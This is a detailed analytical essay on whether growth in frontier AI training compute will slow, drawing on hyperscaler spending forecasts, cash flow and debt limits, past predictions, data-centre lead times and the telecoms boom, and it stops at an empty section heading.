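**Premise 1** is that growth comes mainly from spending, but longer training runs have also contributed. One speaker in Epoch AI's recorded discussion *AI in 2040* estimates that without them training compute would grow 2.5- to 3-fold a year, compared with the usual figure of fivefold. Longer runs do not affect Nesov's figure of 3.55, which compares the speed of training systems, not how long developers run them. But growth in training compute will probably slow before budgets level off, once runs reach their practical maximum length.

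**Premise 2, that spending cannot keep multiplying.** Revenue growth is the strongest evidence that spending won't reach a limit before 2030. SemiAnalysis' *AI Value Capture* reports that Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to perhaps $44 billion during part of 2026. As a benchmark for AI that is only mildly useful to everyone, Nesov used the roughly $100 billion a year that today's technology giants earn. AI that could do a good part of the world's paid work would have a market of tens of trillions of dollars.

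Even so, higher earnings don't postpone the plateau by much. Because costs grow 2.35-fold a year, doubling the most that a developer can spend delays the plateau by only ten months. To continue the trend from 2028 to 2030, a developer would need 5.5 times as much money.

Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* also challenges the same premise. It accepts that spending growth will slow but attributes this to the years it takes to build very large data centres. Crusoe, the company building the Abilene site, aimed to expand it to 1.2 gigawatts two years after construction began, while Meta's Hyperion, at more than 1.5 gigawatts, has a lead time of four to five years. Compute growth could therefore slow while developers still had money to spend.

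**Premise 3 is that only better hardware per dollar remains as a source of growth.** Developers on a flat budget could still train for longer or move chips from other work into their largest run. Nesov concedes the first point and expects runs to last more than three and a half months once training systems improve more slowly. Both measures would make the largest run bigger for a time, but neither can continue indefinitely.

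**Premise 4 is that hardware improves 1.4-fold a year.** Both main objections are that this rate depends on spending, but they imply opposite changes in it. romeo's point about margins implies that compute per dollar would at first improve faster than usual. Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI forecasts, argued that it would later improve more slowly. Chip makers have kept up the pace by spending ever more on research, and if their sales stop growing, their research budgets will too. Todd thought that hardware gains might then drop to near zero, although sales of mobile phones and other devices might pay for some of the research.

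Nesov replied that chips take many years to develop, so research funded by the boom could still produce gains in the 2030s. Nesov also treats the 1.4 figure as a starting point for discussion, is not very confident that the trend will last, and accepts that compute would grow even more slowly if it ended.

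## How high spending could go and when it might stop rising

Four amounts limit how far budgets can rise beyond Nesov's $140 billion training system: what customers pay for AI, how much cash the largest cloud companies generate, how much investors will lend those companies, and how much of national output can go into data centres. All four grow over time, so spending will reach these limits only by growing faster than they do.

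### Revenue from AI

In the discussion under *Slowdown After 2028*, Nesov describes spending that one AI company could plausibly sustain. The company would build 5 gigawatts of data centres every two years for $200 billion, with $140 billion going to computing hardware and $60 billion to buildings, power and cooling. That averages $100 billion a year, about what a technology giant earned in 2025. Nesov is less sure of the timing, and thinks 2 gigawatts in 2028 is more likely, with 5-gigawatt sites following between 2029 and 2031. Capacity might slowly rise to 10 gigawatts later in the 2030s, because a developer could put new chips into old buildings.

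Developers' compute bills are approaching $100 billion a year sooner than those dates suggest. OpenAI expected to pay $50 billion in 2026, and if its bill triples again, it will pass $100 billion in 2027. The comparison is rough, since a bill for rented computing includes electricity and the cloud company's profit. But if AI stays only mildly useful to everyone, these bills will perhaps grow for only another year or two.

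Vicky Redwood of the consultancy Capital Economics made a similar calculation for the whole industry. In many forecasts, the largest cloud companies (hyperscalers) spend more than $1 trillion a year for the next few years. Redwood estimates that yearly AI revenue from outside customers would have to rise tenfold by 2030 to justify this, as the Chinese news site 新浪财经 reported in *凯投宏观：AI投资明年将放缓，2028年恐下滑10%* (2026). Redwood thinks this is possible only if AI disrupts the economy much faster than it has so far and replaces existing companies and workers on a large scale.

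A tenfold rise in four years requires growth of 78% a year. In the third quarter of 2026, revenue grew 103% at Google Cloud, 48% at Microsoft's Azure and 39% at Amazon Web Services, according to 第一财经's *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负* (2026). Only Google Cloud exceeded the 78% rate. But these totals include ordinary cloud services, so AI revenue alone may be growing faster. Anthropic's revenue, for example, rose almost fivefold during part of the year.

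### Cash flow of the largest cloud companies

Epoch AI fitted trends to the accounts of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle from the second quarter of 2023 to the first quarter of 2026. Their capital expenditure grew about 70% a year, while their operating cash flow (the money their businesses bring in before any investment) grew about 23%. If those trends continued, the companies' combined capital expenditure would overtake their operating cash flow around the third quarter of 2026.

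| Company | When spending overtakes cash flow, on trend | Free cash flow in the third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Around mid-2026 | −$33.5 billion |
| Alphabet | First quarter of 2027 | −$9.1 billion |
| Meta | Third quarter of 2027 | −$2.1 billion |
| Microsoft | Third quarter of 2028 | +$18.6 billion |

The combined result for these four companies was about −$26 billion. Oracle's result had turned negative earlier, and Advisor Perspectives (2026) dates the change for all five companies combined to the second quarter. Alphabet's and Meta's results turned negative sooner than their trends implied. Alphabet had unusual costs that quarter, including a European Union fine of $5.2 billion and a growing inventory of its TPU chips. Late deliveries of computing capacity from outside suppliers improved Microsoft's result, because the company invested $45 billion instead of the planned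 $50 billion.

One quarter is weak evidence, but the shortfall will probably last. The credit rating agency S&P Global expects six companies (these five and SpaceX) to have negative free operating cash flow in both 2026 and 2027, with no recovery until about 2029. *Meta joins Big Tech's negative free cash flow club* (Phillips, 2026) describes investors as increasingly wary of the spending.

A company can have negative free cash flow and still be profitable, because it pays for chips up front but charges them against profit over several years. All five companies in Epoch AI's analysis remained profitable. Even without outside money, a company could keep raising its investment as fast as its operating cash flow grows. Spending would then continue to rise, but by 23% a year instead of 70%. With hardware improving 1.4-fold a year, the computing speed that the money buys would grow about 1.7-fold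 a year.

Operating cash flow could also grow faster or slower than in Epoch AI's extrapolation, which does not model the return on the new data centres. If the data centres earn well, the limit on spending rises as spending does.

### Borrowing

Companies can spend more than their operating cash flow by raising outside money. On Epoch AI's trends, the ratio of spending to operating cash flow grows 38% a year, so it doubles in a little over two years. If investors let companies spend twice their operating cash flow, spending could stay on trend until late 2028.

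The four companies in the table had roughly $180 billion of operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026. If that grows 23% a year, spending twice their operating cash flow would by then require more than $1 trillion a year in outside funding. For comparison, JPMorgan expects AI companies to raise $450 billion from investment-grade bonds in 2027, up from $368 billion in 2026, according to 东方财富网's *AI资本开支狂飙进入尾声？* (2026).

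Lenders have already become more selective. Investors bid for nearly five times the bonds on offer in February 2026 but less than twice those on offer in July (Masoni, *Analysis-Among AI crowd, some investors position for slower hyperscaler spending growth*, 2026). After the market absorbed about $75 billion of extra bonds in June and July, the extra interest that some of the companies had to pay over safe debt rose by up to 0.15 percentage points (智通财经, *小摩：AI资本开支持续扩张 科技企业今年发债规模或达5400亿美元*, 2026). That is a small increase for borrowers with high credit ratings, but Oracle, which S&P had downgraded, was already paying almost as much as companies with junk ratings.

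Morgan Stanley tested how much debt the companies could carry, in what it called a theoretical exercise. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Morgan Stanley’s favorite AI stock is 92% exposed to the $1.6 trillion*, gives the results as interest coverage, the number of times a company's earnings could pay its interest. Coverage falls from about 31 to 12 for Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft combined, which leaves them plenty of room to borrow, and from 4 to 1.8 for Oracle and SpaceX. Debt limits could therefore stop Oracle and SpaceX from building well before they stop the other four. SpaceX matters for training because it runs the Colossus data centres.

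Two other sources of finance could raise the limit. JPMorgan thinks the market for loans secured on AI chips could grow to trillions of dollars by the end of the decade. Companies can also rent data centres instead of building them, and hyperscalers have disclosed more than $1.1 trillion in leases that have not yet started. Companies would still need revenue to cover the loan and lease payments, which would continue for years.

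### Shares of national output

Past investment booms give a rough idea of how much an economy can devote to one technology. In its central case, a Brookings paper estimates US spending on AI infrastructure at $10.3 trillion from 2025 through 2032, an average of 3.63% of gross domestic product. The total includes power systems as well as data centres and computing equipment. The yearly share is larger than in two earlier American infrastructure booms, according to EconoTimes' *AI Infrastructure Scenario Would Top Past U.S. Investment Booms by GDP Share*.

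AI spending may be able to reach a record share of US output. Most of the equipment comes from abroad, so the buildout takes up fewer American workers and factories than it would if the equipment were made domestically. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, used the Federal Reserve's economic model to estimate that the buildout had raised US output by only about 0.3%. The extra demand does push up interest rates, which discourages investment in housing and similar sectors, but these figures don't establish a maximum share of output for AI spending.

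In a 2020 report on AI timelines, Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, treated 1% of US GDP as an important threshold for the cost of a single training run. Epoch AI adopted this threshold in 2023 and converted it to $233 billion, using 2021 GDP.

This threshold allows far more spending than Nesov's because it applies to the amortised cost of one run. If a developer writes off its hardware over two years, a three-and-a-half-month run accounts for about 15% of the purchase price. A $233 billion run of that length would need hardware worth about $1.6 trillion, 11 times Nesov's $140 billion. A nine-month run at the same cost would need about $620 billion.

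### The case for a far higher ceiling

Nesov's limit of $100 billion a year would be far too low if AI took over much of the world's paid work. Suppose the world pays $40 trillion a year for work, AI does a tenth of it, and customers pay half the old wage for that share. AI companies would then take in $2 trillion a year, 20 times Nesov's figure and about twice what the industry invested in 2026.

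In Epoch AI's GATE model, published in 2025, more compute lets AI take over more tasks, automation raises output, and the added output pays for more compute. The model calculates the investment path that gives people the most benefit from consumption over time, with later benefits counting for less. With its default settings, that path starts with an immediate investment of about $25 trillion in AI, roughly a fifth of the world's yearly output.

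That result is a recommendation under the model's assumptions, and there are good reasons to doubt anyone would follow it. Real investors have to guess whether enough compute will automate nearly all work, which investors in the model know in advance. The optimum also includes benefits to everyone, but a company invests only for the part it can collect as revenue, and competition may pass most of the gains to customers.

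Physical supply is another objection. The model includes a cost for expanding quickly, but $25 trillion is about 25 times what the industry spent in 2026, and chip factories could not increase their output that fast at any price. Epoch AI separately estimates that lengthening construction times alone would delay a trillion-dollar cluster from about 2030 to about 2035.

The model still shows how much the spending ceiling depends on automation. If AI can replace most paid work, even a small chance of success could justify budgets well above $140 billion. Redwood's calculation also depends on automation, because revenue would rise tenfold only if AI replaced workers on a large scale. High and low estimates of the ceiling therefore differ mostly in how capable they assume AI will be by about 2030.

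### Earlier predictions

People have predicted the end of rapid compute growth since at least 2018. Five forecasts are specific enough to check, although two have had little time to prove right or wrong.

OpenAI's *AI and Compute* (2018) estimated that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, or grown 11.5-fold a year, and warned against assuming that the trend would soon end. OpenAI put the total growth by late 2017 at 300,000-fold. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, estimated that one of the largest models of 2020 used 600,000 times as much compute as the same 2012 starting point. If both estimates are right, the record only doubled in about two and a half years, while the trend would have raised it more than 400-fold.

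OpenAI had measured a few years of exceptionally fast growth in training compute, and the rate did not last. Lack of money did not cause the slowdown. The most expensive run in Epoch AI's 2023 study, for Google's 2022 model Minerva, cost only $3.27 million by the study's method.

Ryan Carey replied to OpenAI in a 2018 article for AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI. Carey argued that such fast growth would soon become unaffordable and could continue for at most 3.5 to 10 years, until between 2022 and 2028 at the latest, depending on budgets and on how quickly compute became cheaper. The trend ended before 2022, so the forecast was correct as an upper bound, but the outcome doesn't show whether Carey's spending limits were right.

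Cotra's 2020 report assumed that the largest run would cost about $1 billion in 2025 and around $100 billion by 2040, growth of about 1.4-fold a year. The 2025 figure was close, since GPT-4.5 cost about $400 million to train and a run of Grok 4's size costs about $700 million at $2 per chip per hour and 40% utilisation. The growth rate looks too low, because training costs have risen 3.5-fold a year since 2020.

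CSET's *AI and Compute* (2022) concluded that the growth of the previous decade could not last and that a slowdown might already have begun, because training was expensive, AI chips were in short supply, and very large runs were hard to coordinate across many processors. CSET expected researchers to rely less on adding compute and more on better algorithms and specialised applications.

Whether CSET was right depends on which growth rate is the standard. Compute did stop growing at OpenAI's rate of 11.5-fold a year. But it has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, close to the 5.3-fold a year implied by a 600,000-fold increase over eight years. The three obstacles were real but further away than CSET thought. Developers spent more, chip makers produced more, and engineers learned to run far larger systems.

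Epoch AI's 2023 study made two projections of when the most expensive training run would cost $233 billion. The first assumed that costs would keep growing about 3.1-fold a year, the rate across all 124 systems in the study, and gave 2032. The second, the study's best guess, started from $380 million in 2025 and assumed growth of about 1.6-fold a year after that. It gave 2040, with a 90% interval from 2033 to 2062.

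The best guess was also close for 2025. Its growth rate was based partly on 25 unusually large systems, whose costs had grown only 1.6-fold a year. Very expensive early runs, such as AlphaGo Zero's, made later growth look slow. Cottier and colleagues later found that costs were growing 2.4-fold a year. At that rate, costs would rise from $700 million in mid-2025 to $233 billion in about 2032, the same year as in the simple extrapolation.

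| Forecast | Prediction | Outcome by late 2026 | Where the error lay |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2018 | 11.5-fold growth a year may continue | The rate had broken by 2020 | Growth rate too high |
| Carey, 2018 | That rate ends between 2022 and 2028 at the latest | It ended sooner | None as an upper bound |
| Cotra, 2020 | $1 billion in 2025, then about 1.4-fold a year | Largest run of 2025 near $0.7 billion | Growth rate probably too low |
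| CSET, 2022 | Growth of the past decade cannot continue | About fivefold growth continued | Limits were further off |
| Epoch AI, 2023 | $380 million in 2025, then 1.6-fold a year | Largest run of 2025 near $0.7 billion | Growth rate probably too low |

The conclusion about Cotra and Epoch AI is only probable because both growth rates apply from 2025, and developers have disclosed little about the cost of later runs. The two slow forecasts could still prove accurate if the cost of the largest runs is no longer growing as fast as developers' compute bills.

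Spending has not yet reached a ceiling, so the five forecasts cannot show where one is. They do show that forecasters since 2020 have tended to predict a slowdown too early, which is a reason to distrust precise dates for a plateau. But the case for a limit is stronger than it was in 2022, when the largest training runs cost a tiny part of a technology company's income. In 2026, investment exceeded the operating cash flow of the companies that build most of the data centres.

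### Forecasts for 2027 and 2028

Actual spending was still rising fast in autumn 2026. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) calculates from company results that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together spent more than $210 billion in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier. The four companies planned to spend $720–740 billion for the full year.

Most analysts expect spending to grow strongly again in 2027 and much more slowly in 2028. The figures for TrendForce, a market research firm, come from Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*. Several of the others appear in 文's (2026) survey of forecasts, *算力狂欢的“倒计时”，投行测算AI资本开支拐点渐近*.

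| Forecaster | What the series covers | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TrendForce | Five American and four Chinese cloud companies | $957 billion | Over $1.5 trillion (+60%) | not given |
| JPMorgan | AI-related capital expenditure | not given | $1.4 trillion (almost double) | Quarterly growth near zero early in the year |
| Morgan Stanley, October | Hyperscalers and specialised AI cloud companies, including leases | $980 billion | $1.58 trillion (+60%) | $1.8 trillion (+14%) |
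| Goldman Sachs | Hyperscalers | $800 billion (implied) | $1.2 trillion (+50%) | not given |
| UBS, July | Hyperscalers | $673 billion | +25% | +6% |
| Capital Economics | A few hyperscalers | $800 billion | Slower growth | about −10% |

Morgan Stanley warns that growth in cloud companies' spending will slow to 12% in 2028. The London research firm Entext expects growth of about 25% in 2027, half of Goldman Sachs' forecast. The forecasts all show spending growth slowing, but they differ widely on when and by how much.

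JPMorgan's near-zero quarterly growth for 2028 and Morgan Stanley's 12 to 14% yearly growth differ partly because one compares quarters and the other compares years. If spending rises 10% a quarter through 2027 and then stays flat, the 2028 total is still 15% higher than the 2027 total, because spending stays at the level of 2027's last and highest quarter. The two figures could therefore describe almost the same path.

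JPMorgan's longer-term forecast also seems to show spending levelling off. The bank expects the industry to add 151 gigawatts of data centres from 2027 to 2031 at a cost of $7 trillion. That averages $1.4 trillion a year, the same as its forecast for 2027. If both figures cover the same kinds of spending, spending can exceed its 2027 level in some of those years only if it falls below that level in others.

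The consensus among analysts is more optimistic. According to Apollo's *Peak Growth in AI Capex May Be Behind Us*, they expect hyperscaler spending to rise from about $1 trillion in 2026 to roughly $2 trillion by 2030. That averages 19% growth a year, much slower than during the boom but too fast to count as a plateau, even after inflation. Only Capital Economics forecasts a fall in yearly spending in 2028. UBS's forecast of 6% growth would be close to a plateau after inflation.

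All these forecasts change quickly. The consensus forecast for 2026 rose from about $485 billion in January to about $730 billion in July, according to The Next Web (2026). By October, the companies' own plans exceeded UBS's July figure by at least 7%. Morgan Stanley argues that analysts underestimated spending by 38% on average during the personal computer, internet, mobile phone and cloud computing booms. But analysts who underestimate spending during a boom can also overestimate it when the boom ends, so the upward revisions do not make a fall in 2028 less likely.

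Two Morgan Stanley forecasts give similar totals for 2028 but very different growth rates. In September 2026 one of the bank's analysts expected cloud spending of $900 billion or more in 2026, $1.2 trillion in 2027 and $1.6 trillion in 2028, according to 王 (2026), *摩根士丹利预计明年全球云端资本支出1.2万亿美元，存储超一半*. That implies growth of about a third in both 2027 and 2028. The October series, which has a somewhat wider scope, has growth of 60% in 2027 and 14% in 2028. The two totals for 2028 differ by only an eighth, so much of the apparent slowdown that year comes from the October series' higher forecast for 2027.

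### What industry totals leave out

The series above differ in which companies they include. TrendForce counts Google, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle, ByteDance, Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu, but not SpaceX, one of the largest buyers of AI chips. In Morgan Stanley's model, SpaceX and Amazon Web Services together provide about 54% of Nvidia's revenue from hyperscalers in 2027 and 72% of its growth. A forecaster who leaves out SpaceX could miss a large rise in spending by a company that trains its own frontier models.

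Spending totals also depend on whether they include leases. Morgan Stanley includes about $195 billion of data centre leases in its 2027 total, although such leases never appear as capital expenditure in a cash flow statement. Switching from building data centres to renting them would therefore lower reported capital expenditure without reducing the computing power available for training.

Spending can also rise without adding computing power. Amazon raised its 2026 spending plan from $200 billion to about $220 billion, and its finance chief attributed most of the increase to the cost of memory, with no change in what the company would build. Morgan Stanley's September forecast puts memory, excluding the fast kind attached to AI chips, at 48% of cloud spending in 2026 and 53% in 2027. With those shares, total spending grows by a third, but spending on everything other than this memory grows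 by only about 20%.

These memory shares are hard to reconcile with Morgan Stanley's October report, which expects Nvidia to receive nearly $700 billion of the 2027 spending. If memory took another half of the budget, almost nothing would be left for buildings and power. The exact shares are therefore doubtful, but Amazon's explanation supports the idea that higher prices account for some of the growth in spending. When memory gets cheaper, spending could fall while developers receive as much computing power as before.

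The largest training runs cost far less than the industry spends in total. At rental prices, a run of Grok 4's size costs less than 0.1% of TrendForce's 2026 total for industry spending. But in the $200 billion project that Nesov describes, a single developer would spend about a fifth of that total.

Total industry spending could fall without reducing training budgets if cloud companies cut other projects first. Developers that depend on outside money might cut training even before total spending fell. The forecasts for 2028 are therefore better evidence about when money will become scarce for the industry than about when the largest training runs will stop growing.

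## Whether the slowdown would be gradual or sudden

Spending on training systems could stop rising in three ways. It could taper, growing a little less each year until it levels off. It could grow at full speed until it reaches some level and then stay there, as in Nesov's original calculation. Or it could overshoot what customers will pay for, fall, and recover later from a lower base. Most bank forecasts for 2027 and 2028 describe a taper, though Capital Economics expects spending to shrink in 2028.

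Much depends on whether investors wait for one generation of data centres to earn money before committing to the next. If they wait, growth slows by itself. If they commit early and demand disappoints, they will have paid for capacity that is not yet needed.

### The case for a taper

Yafah Edelman and Anson Ho of Epoch AI argued in 2025 that investors will scale up about tenfold at a time, putting each generation to work and checking what it earns before paying for the next. They expect each wait to be longer than the last. They point to the cost of larger jumps. The hardware for the second phase of xAI's Colossus cost nearly $10 billion, and a thousandfold increase in compute from there would cost at least a thousand times as much, or about $10 trillion, with very uncertain returns. When Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, tried to raise $7 trillion in early 2024, investors and chip makers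 reacted with disbelief.

The wait depends on the lead time, which here means the time from planning a new model to having it in use. Larger investments have longer lead times because larger systems need things that take longer to build.

| What holds the developer up | Investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Renting chips | Under $30 million | About zero |
| Buying chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months |
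| Building a data centre | $3 billion | 1 to 2 years |
| Building a very large data centre or a power plant | $10 to 30 billion | 2 to 3 years |
| Upgrading a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Building a new leading-edge chip factory | $300 billion | 4 to 5 years |

Meta needed six months to add 10,000 A100 chips to a cluster. Upgrading a chip factory takes two years, mainly because new machines take 12 to 18 months to arrive. New factories in the United States have taken about two and a half years to build, not counting permits and preparation. A developer spending $300 billion might need tens or hundreds of millions of chips, but TSMC made only one to two million H100s in 2024.

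The lead time grows by about a year for every tenfold increase in compute. Edelman and Ho applied this to OpenAI, which had more than $15 billion worth of compute in 2025 and was increasing it 2.2-fold a year. At that pace, it would reach $1 trillion around 2030. Longer lead times would delay that to around 2035, reducing growth to 1.5-fold a year. These are dollar amounts, so with hardware improving 1.4-fold a year, computing speed would grow about 2.1-fold a year instead of 3.1-fold.

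Five years is a surprisingly long delay, because going from $15 billion to $1 trillion takes only 1.8 tenfold steps, and one extra year per step adds less than two years. Edelman and Ho write that the delays accumulate, but they do not show the calculation. One way to roughly reproduce their result is to assume that investors wait out the full lead time at every step. The lead time rises from about two years at $15 billion to nearly four at $1 trillion, and an average of 2.9 years over 1.8 steps makes 5.3 years. If investors order the next data centre before the current one is finished, the delay shrinks to about two years.

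Edelman and Ho also give reasons why lead times might grow less than they expect. Investors might not need to wait for a product if better benchmarks let them predict early what a model will earn. Companies can also shorten lead times by applying for permits before they have the money, or by paying more for speed. xAI built the first Colossus in 122 days, when a project of that size typically takes about two years. A government could do much more than any company to shorten lead times, and robots might one day speed up construction. Edelman and Ho find it plausible that a tenfold step adds only four months instead of eight (their central estimate in that passage is eight months, not a year). They remain confident that lead times will grow, but not about how much that will slow spending.

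They also limited the argument to a developer's total compute. They thought training runs could keep growing fivefold a year for another year or two if developers gave training a larger share of that total.

### Construction times since 2025

Later data suggest that very large sites take less time to build than Edelman and Ho feared. Epoch AI's November 2026 figure for a gigawatt data centre is 2.1 years. OpenAI's Abilene site takes about two years to build, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. The target for Colossus 2 was 12 months, as Quartz (2026) reported.

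In the 2025 table, a $3 billion data centre takes about a year and a half. If a site costing ten times as much takes 2.1 years, the tenfold increase in cost added about seven months, close to the lower of the two central estimates. But the two lead times start at different points. Epoch AI measures from when satellite images or permits show work on the land to when the site first reaches one gigawatt, which leaves out the months spent finding a site, financing it and negotiating for power.

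Meta's Hyperion was the slowest project that Edelman and Ho cited, with completion expected in late 2029 or 2030. Epoch AI now expects it to have 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028, more than twice as many as Colossus 2. Growth at the largest sites has not slowed either. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record for computing capacity has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown 3.3-fold a year. OpenAI's compute bill grew 2.2-fold in the year to mid-2025 and was on course to triple in 2026.

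The predicted taper had not appeared by late 2026, but this does not refute the prediction, because the longest lead times in the table apply to investments of around $300 billion, which no developer has reached. Labour could also become scarce, which Edelman and Ho did not account for. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Thoughts on the AI buildout* is generally optimistic about how fast supply can expand, but notes that the 1.2-gigawatt Abilene site employs more than 5,000 people. At that ratio, 100 gigawatts would need about 417,000 workers. The United States has about 800,000 electricians and 8 million construction workers.

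### Nesov's projection to 2031

In 2026 Nesov projected pretraining compute year by year, with growth tapering from 2028. The projection assumes that each model trains for three months at 40% utilisation, on hardware that was ready by the end of the previous year.

| Model year | Power used for pretraining | Pretraining compute (FLOP, 8-bit) | Growth on previous year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 0.3 GW | 1.3 × 10²⁷ | – |
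| 2027 | 1 GW | 6 × 10²⁷ | 4.6× |
| 2028 | 3 GW | 2 × 10²⁸ | 3.3× |
| 2029 | 5 GW | 8 × 10²⁸ | 4× |
| 2030 | 7 GW | 1 × 10²⁹ | 1.3× |
| 2031 | 11 GW | 2.2 × 10²⁹ | 2.2× |

In Nesov's forecast, compute grows 3.9-fold a year from 2026 to 2028 (15-fold in total) and 2.2-fold a year from 2028 to 2031 (11-fold in total). Growth slows because of the supply of power and chips. Nesov expects a leading developer to have 10 gigawatts at the end of 2027, 17 at the end of 2028, 28 at the end of 2029 and 40 at the end of 2030. That is growth of about 1.6-fold a year, compared with roughly threefold a year through 2027. Pretraining takes a quarter to a third of total compute throughout.

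The yearly figures are uneven because chips come in generations. Nvidia's Rubin chips are 4.4 times as fast at 8-bit arithmetic as at 16-bit, while older chips were only twice as fast. Most of the gain in 2029 comes from this difference, and in 16-bit arithmetic compute would grow a little under twofold that year. In 2030 the newest chips are used to serve the largest models, so pretraining runs on Rubin. Growth in the largest runs would almost stop and then pick up again, even though developers had been adding power throughout.

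Nesov's December 2026 revision, in the thread started by backslashN, cut the compute estimate for Anthropic's next large model to a quarter of its earlier value but hardly changed the growth rate. Compute would still grow fivefold from Fable 5.0 to that model, compared with 4.6-fold in the table. If the estimates for later years are also divided by four, the 2031 model takes about 5.5 × 10²⁸ FLOP and growth slows at the same pace as before. But smaller runs also leave spare hardware, which a developer could use to keep increasing training compute after 2028.

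In a discussion under *Since the end of (very weak) training scaling laws*, Nesov had earlier predicted that growth would taper at a much lower level, with training compute growing barely faster than price-performance once each company had 10 gigawatts. The 2026 projection reaches 10 gigawatts at the end of 2027 and has compute growing 2.2-fold a year after that, so forecasts of when a taper will end evidently shift at least as much as forecasts of when it will begin.

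### How the telecoms boom ended

Telecoms companies in the late 1990s invested without waiting for returns. Noam (2006), in *Fundamental instability*, describes how they built networks far ahead of demand, with capital expenditure on long-distance networks growing 29% a year from 1996 to 2001. Some carriers ended up with more than 90% of their optical fibre unused. Circuit prices fell by 50 to 70% a year between 1998 and 2003, and the industry's capital investment dropped by half. It stabilised in 2004 and partly recovered, but not to boom levels.

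Demand kept growing the whole time. Industry officials had been saying that the internet was doubling every 90 days, or growing about 17-fold a year, but it was growing about twofold a year, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond. That was too little to fill all the new networks, so carriers cut prices, their profits and share prices fell, and investors stopped supplying capital. *What investment patterns across equipment and industries tell us*, a study of US capital expenditure, also attributes the surge of 2000 to profit expectations that were too high.

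Noam thinks slow feedback was one of the causes. Networks take years to build, so companies keep adding capacity long after they have enough. Edelman and Ho think the same lead times slow spending. Both can be right, because investors who wait for results spend more slowly when lead times are long, while those who don't wait can build too much before the results come in.

Credit made the swing larger. Rising share prices let companies borrow more against their assets, and falling prices stopped them from borrowing. Worldwide, the industry built up more than $1 trillion of debt. Suppliers did worse than carriers. According to the Dallas Fed, an index of US communications equipment makers fell 86% between March 2000 and September 2001, while one of long-distance carriers fell 65%. Research in the industry also declined, and Todd expects the same to happen to chip research if sales stop growing.

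### Whether AI spending could fall the same way

AI companies do not seem to be waiting for returns before committing to more spending. The largest cloud companies have signed leases that have not yet started, and developers plan new gigawatt sites before the current ones have operated for long.

The technology companies also depend more and more on debt. Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, expects the industry to invest about $11 trillion from 2024 to 2029, as 许 reports in *SemiAnalysis创始人：到2028年，全球大部分AI算力只属于两家公司*. Even if the companies invested all their operating cash flow, about $6 trillion, they would have to borrow the other 45%. If lenders refused, spending over the period would be 45% lower, a cut nearly as deep as the one in telecoms. The cut could be deeper in 2028, because the companies paid for the early years mostly with their own cash.

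A few customers account for a growing share of demand. Patel estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic are taking about 30% of the computing power added in 2026, and expects them to take 70 to 80% in 2028. If they split that equally, and one of them halved its orders in 2028, world demand for new AI compute would fall by about 19%, compared with 7 or 8% in 2026.

Patel is not predicting such a collapse. By his estimate, a megawatt of computing capacity costs $10 to 15 million and brings Anthropic about $50 million, so lenders have good reason to keep lending. Epoch AI also concluded from Anthropic's expansion that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit on compute growth. There is no glut yet, and chip rental prices rose in the first half of 2026, whereas circuit prices were collapsing while the telecoms companies were still building.

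A glut of AI chips would clear sooner than a glut of optical fibre, because chips become outdated within several years, while unused fibre stays useful for decades and competes with new cables. Spending on AI could therefore recover from a fall faster than spending on fibre, although the fall might be just as steep.

### How long the chip fleet would keep growing

Even if spending suddenly stopped rising, growth in the total speed of all working chips would slow gradually. Suppose that spending on chips has doubled every year, each dollar buys 1.4 times as much speed as the year before, and chips last five years. The speed bought each year then grows 2.8-fold a year, and so does the total speed of all working chips. The table shows what happens if spending then stays flat, counting the speed bought in the last year of the boom as 1.

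| Years after the boom | Speed bought that year | Speed of the fleet | Growth of the fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.55 | 2.8× |
| 1 | 1.40 | 2.93 | 1.9× |
| 2 | 1.96 | 4.84 | 1.65× |
| 3 | 2.74 | 7.46 | 1.54× |
| 4 | 3.84 | 10.95 | 1.47× |
| 5 | 5.38 | 15.32 | 1.4× |

The fleet in year 1, made up of chips from that year and the previous four, totals 1.40 + 1.00 + 0.36 + 0.13 + 0.05 = 2.93. The oldest chips retire each year, and because they were bought when budgets were tiny, the fleet adds far more than it loses. The last chips of the boom don't retire until year 5, and from then on the fleet grows no faster than price-performance.

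Growth would slow more suddenly for training systems built entirely from new chips than for the fleet as a whole. If these systems take a constant share of each year's purchases, their growth drops from 2.8-fold to 1.4-fold in the first year. A developer that can spread one run over several sites and generations of chips could do better for a while. By year 5 the fleet has grown 9.9-fold and the newest system 5.4-fold, so spreading a run this way could increase its compute by a factor of at most 1.8.

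If spending halves in year 1, as it did in telecoms, and then stays at that level, the newest system is 30% slower than the boom's last system, and new systems do not overtake that one until year 3. The fleet still grows every year, 1.44-fold in the first year and at its slowest 1.28-fold in year 5, when the large purchases from the end of the boom are retired.

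## The growth that remains when money, power or chip supply is the limit

On a flat budget, new training systems get faster only as price-performance improves, about 1.4-fold a year. But a training system also needs electricity and chips, and either could run short before money does. The speed of the largest system a developer can build is the smallest of three amounts:

- budget × speed per dollar
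- power supply × speed per watt
- available chip area × speed per unit of area

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) estimated that xAI's Colossus had a peak speed of 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP per second in March 2025, with hardware worth $7 billion and a power need of 300 megawatts. A developer with $14 billion could afford twice that speed. But with only 450 megawatts of power, it could run just 1.5 times as much of the same hardware, and any chips it bought beyond that would sit unused.

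Once the scarce input stops growing, compute grows only as fast as developers get more speed from each dollar, watt or square millimetre of chip.

### When money is the limit

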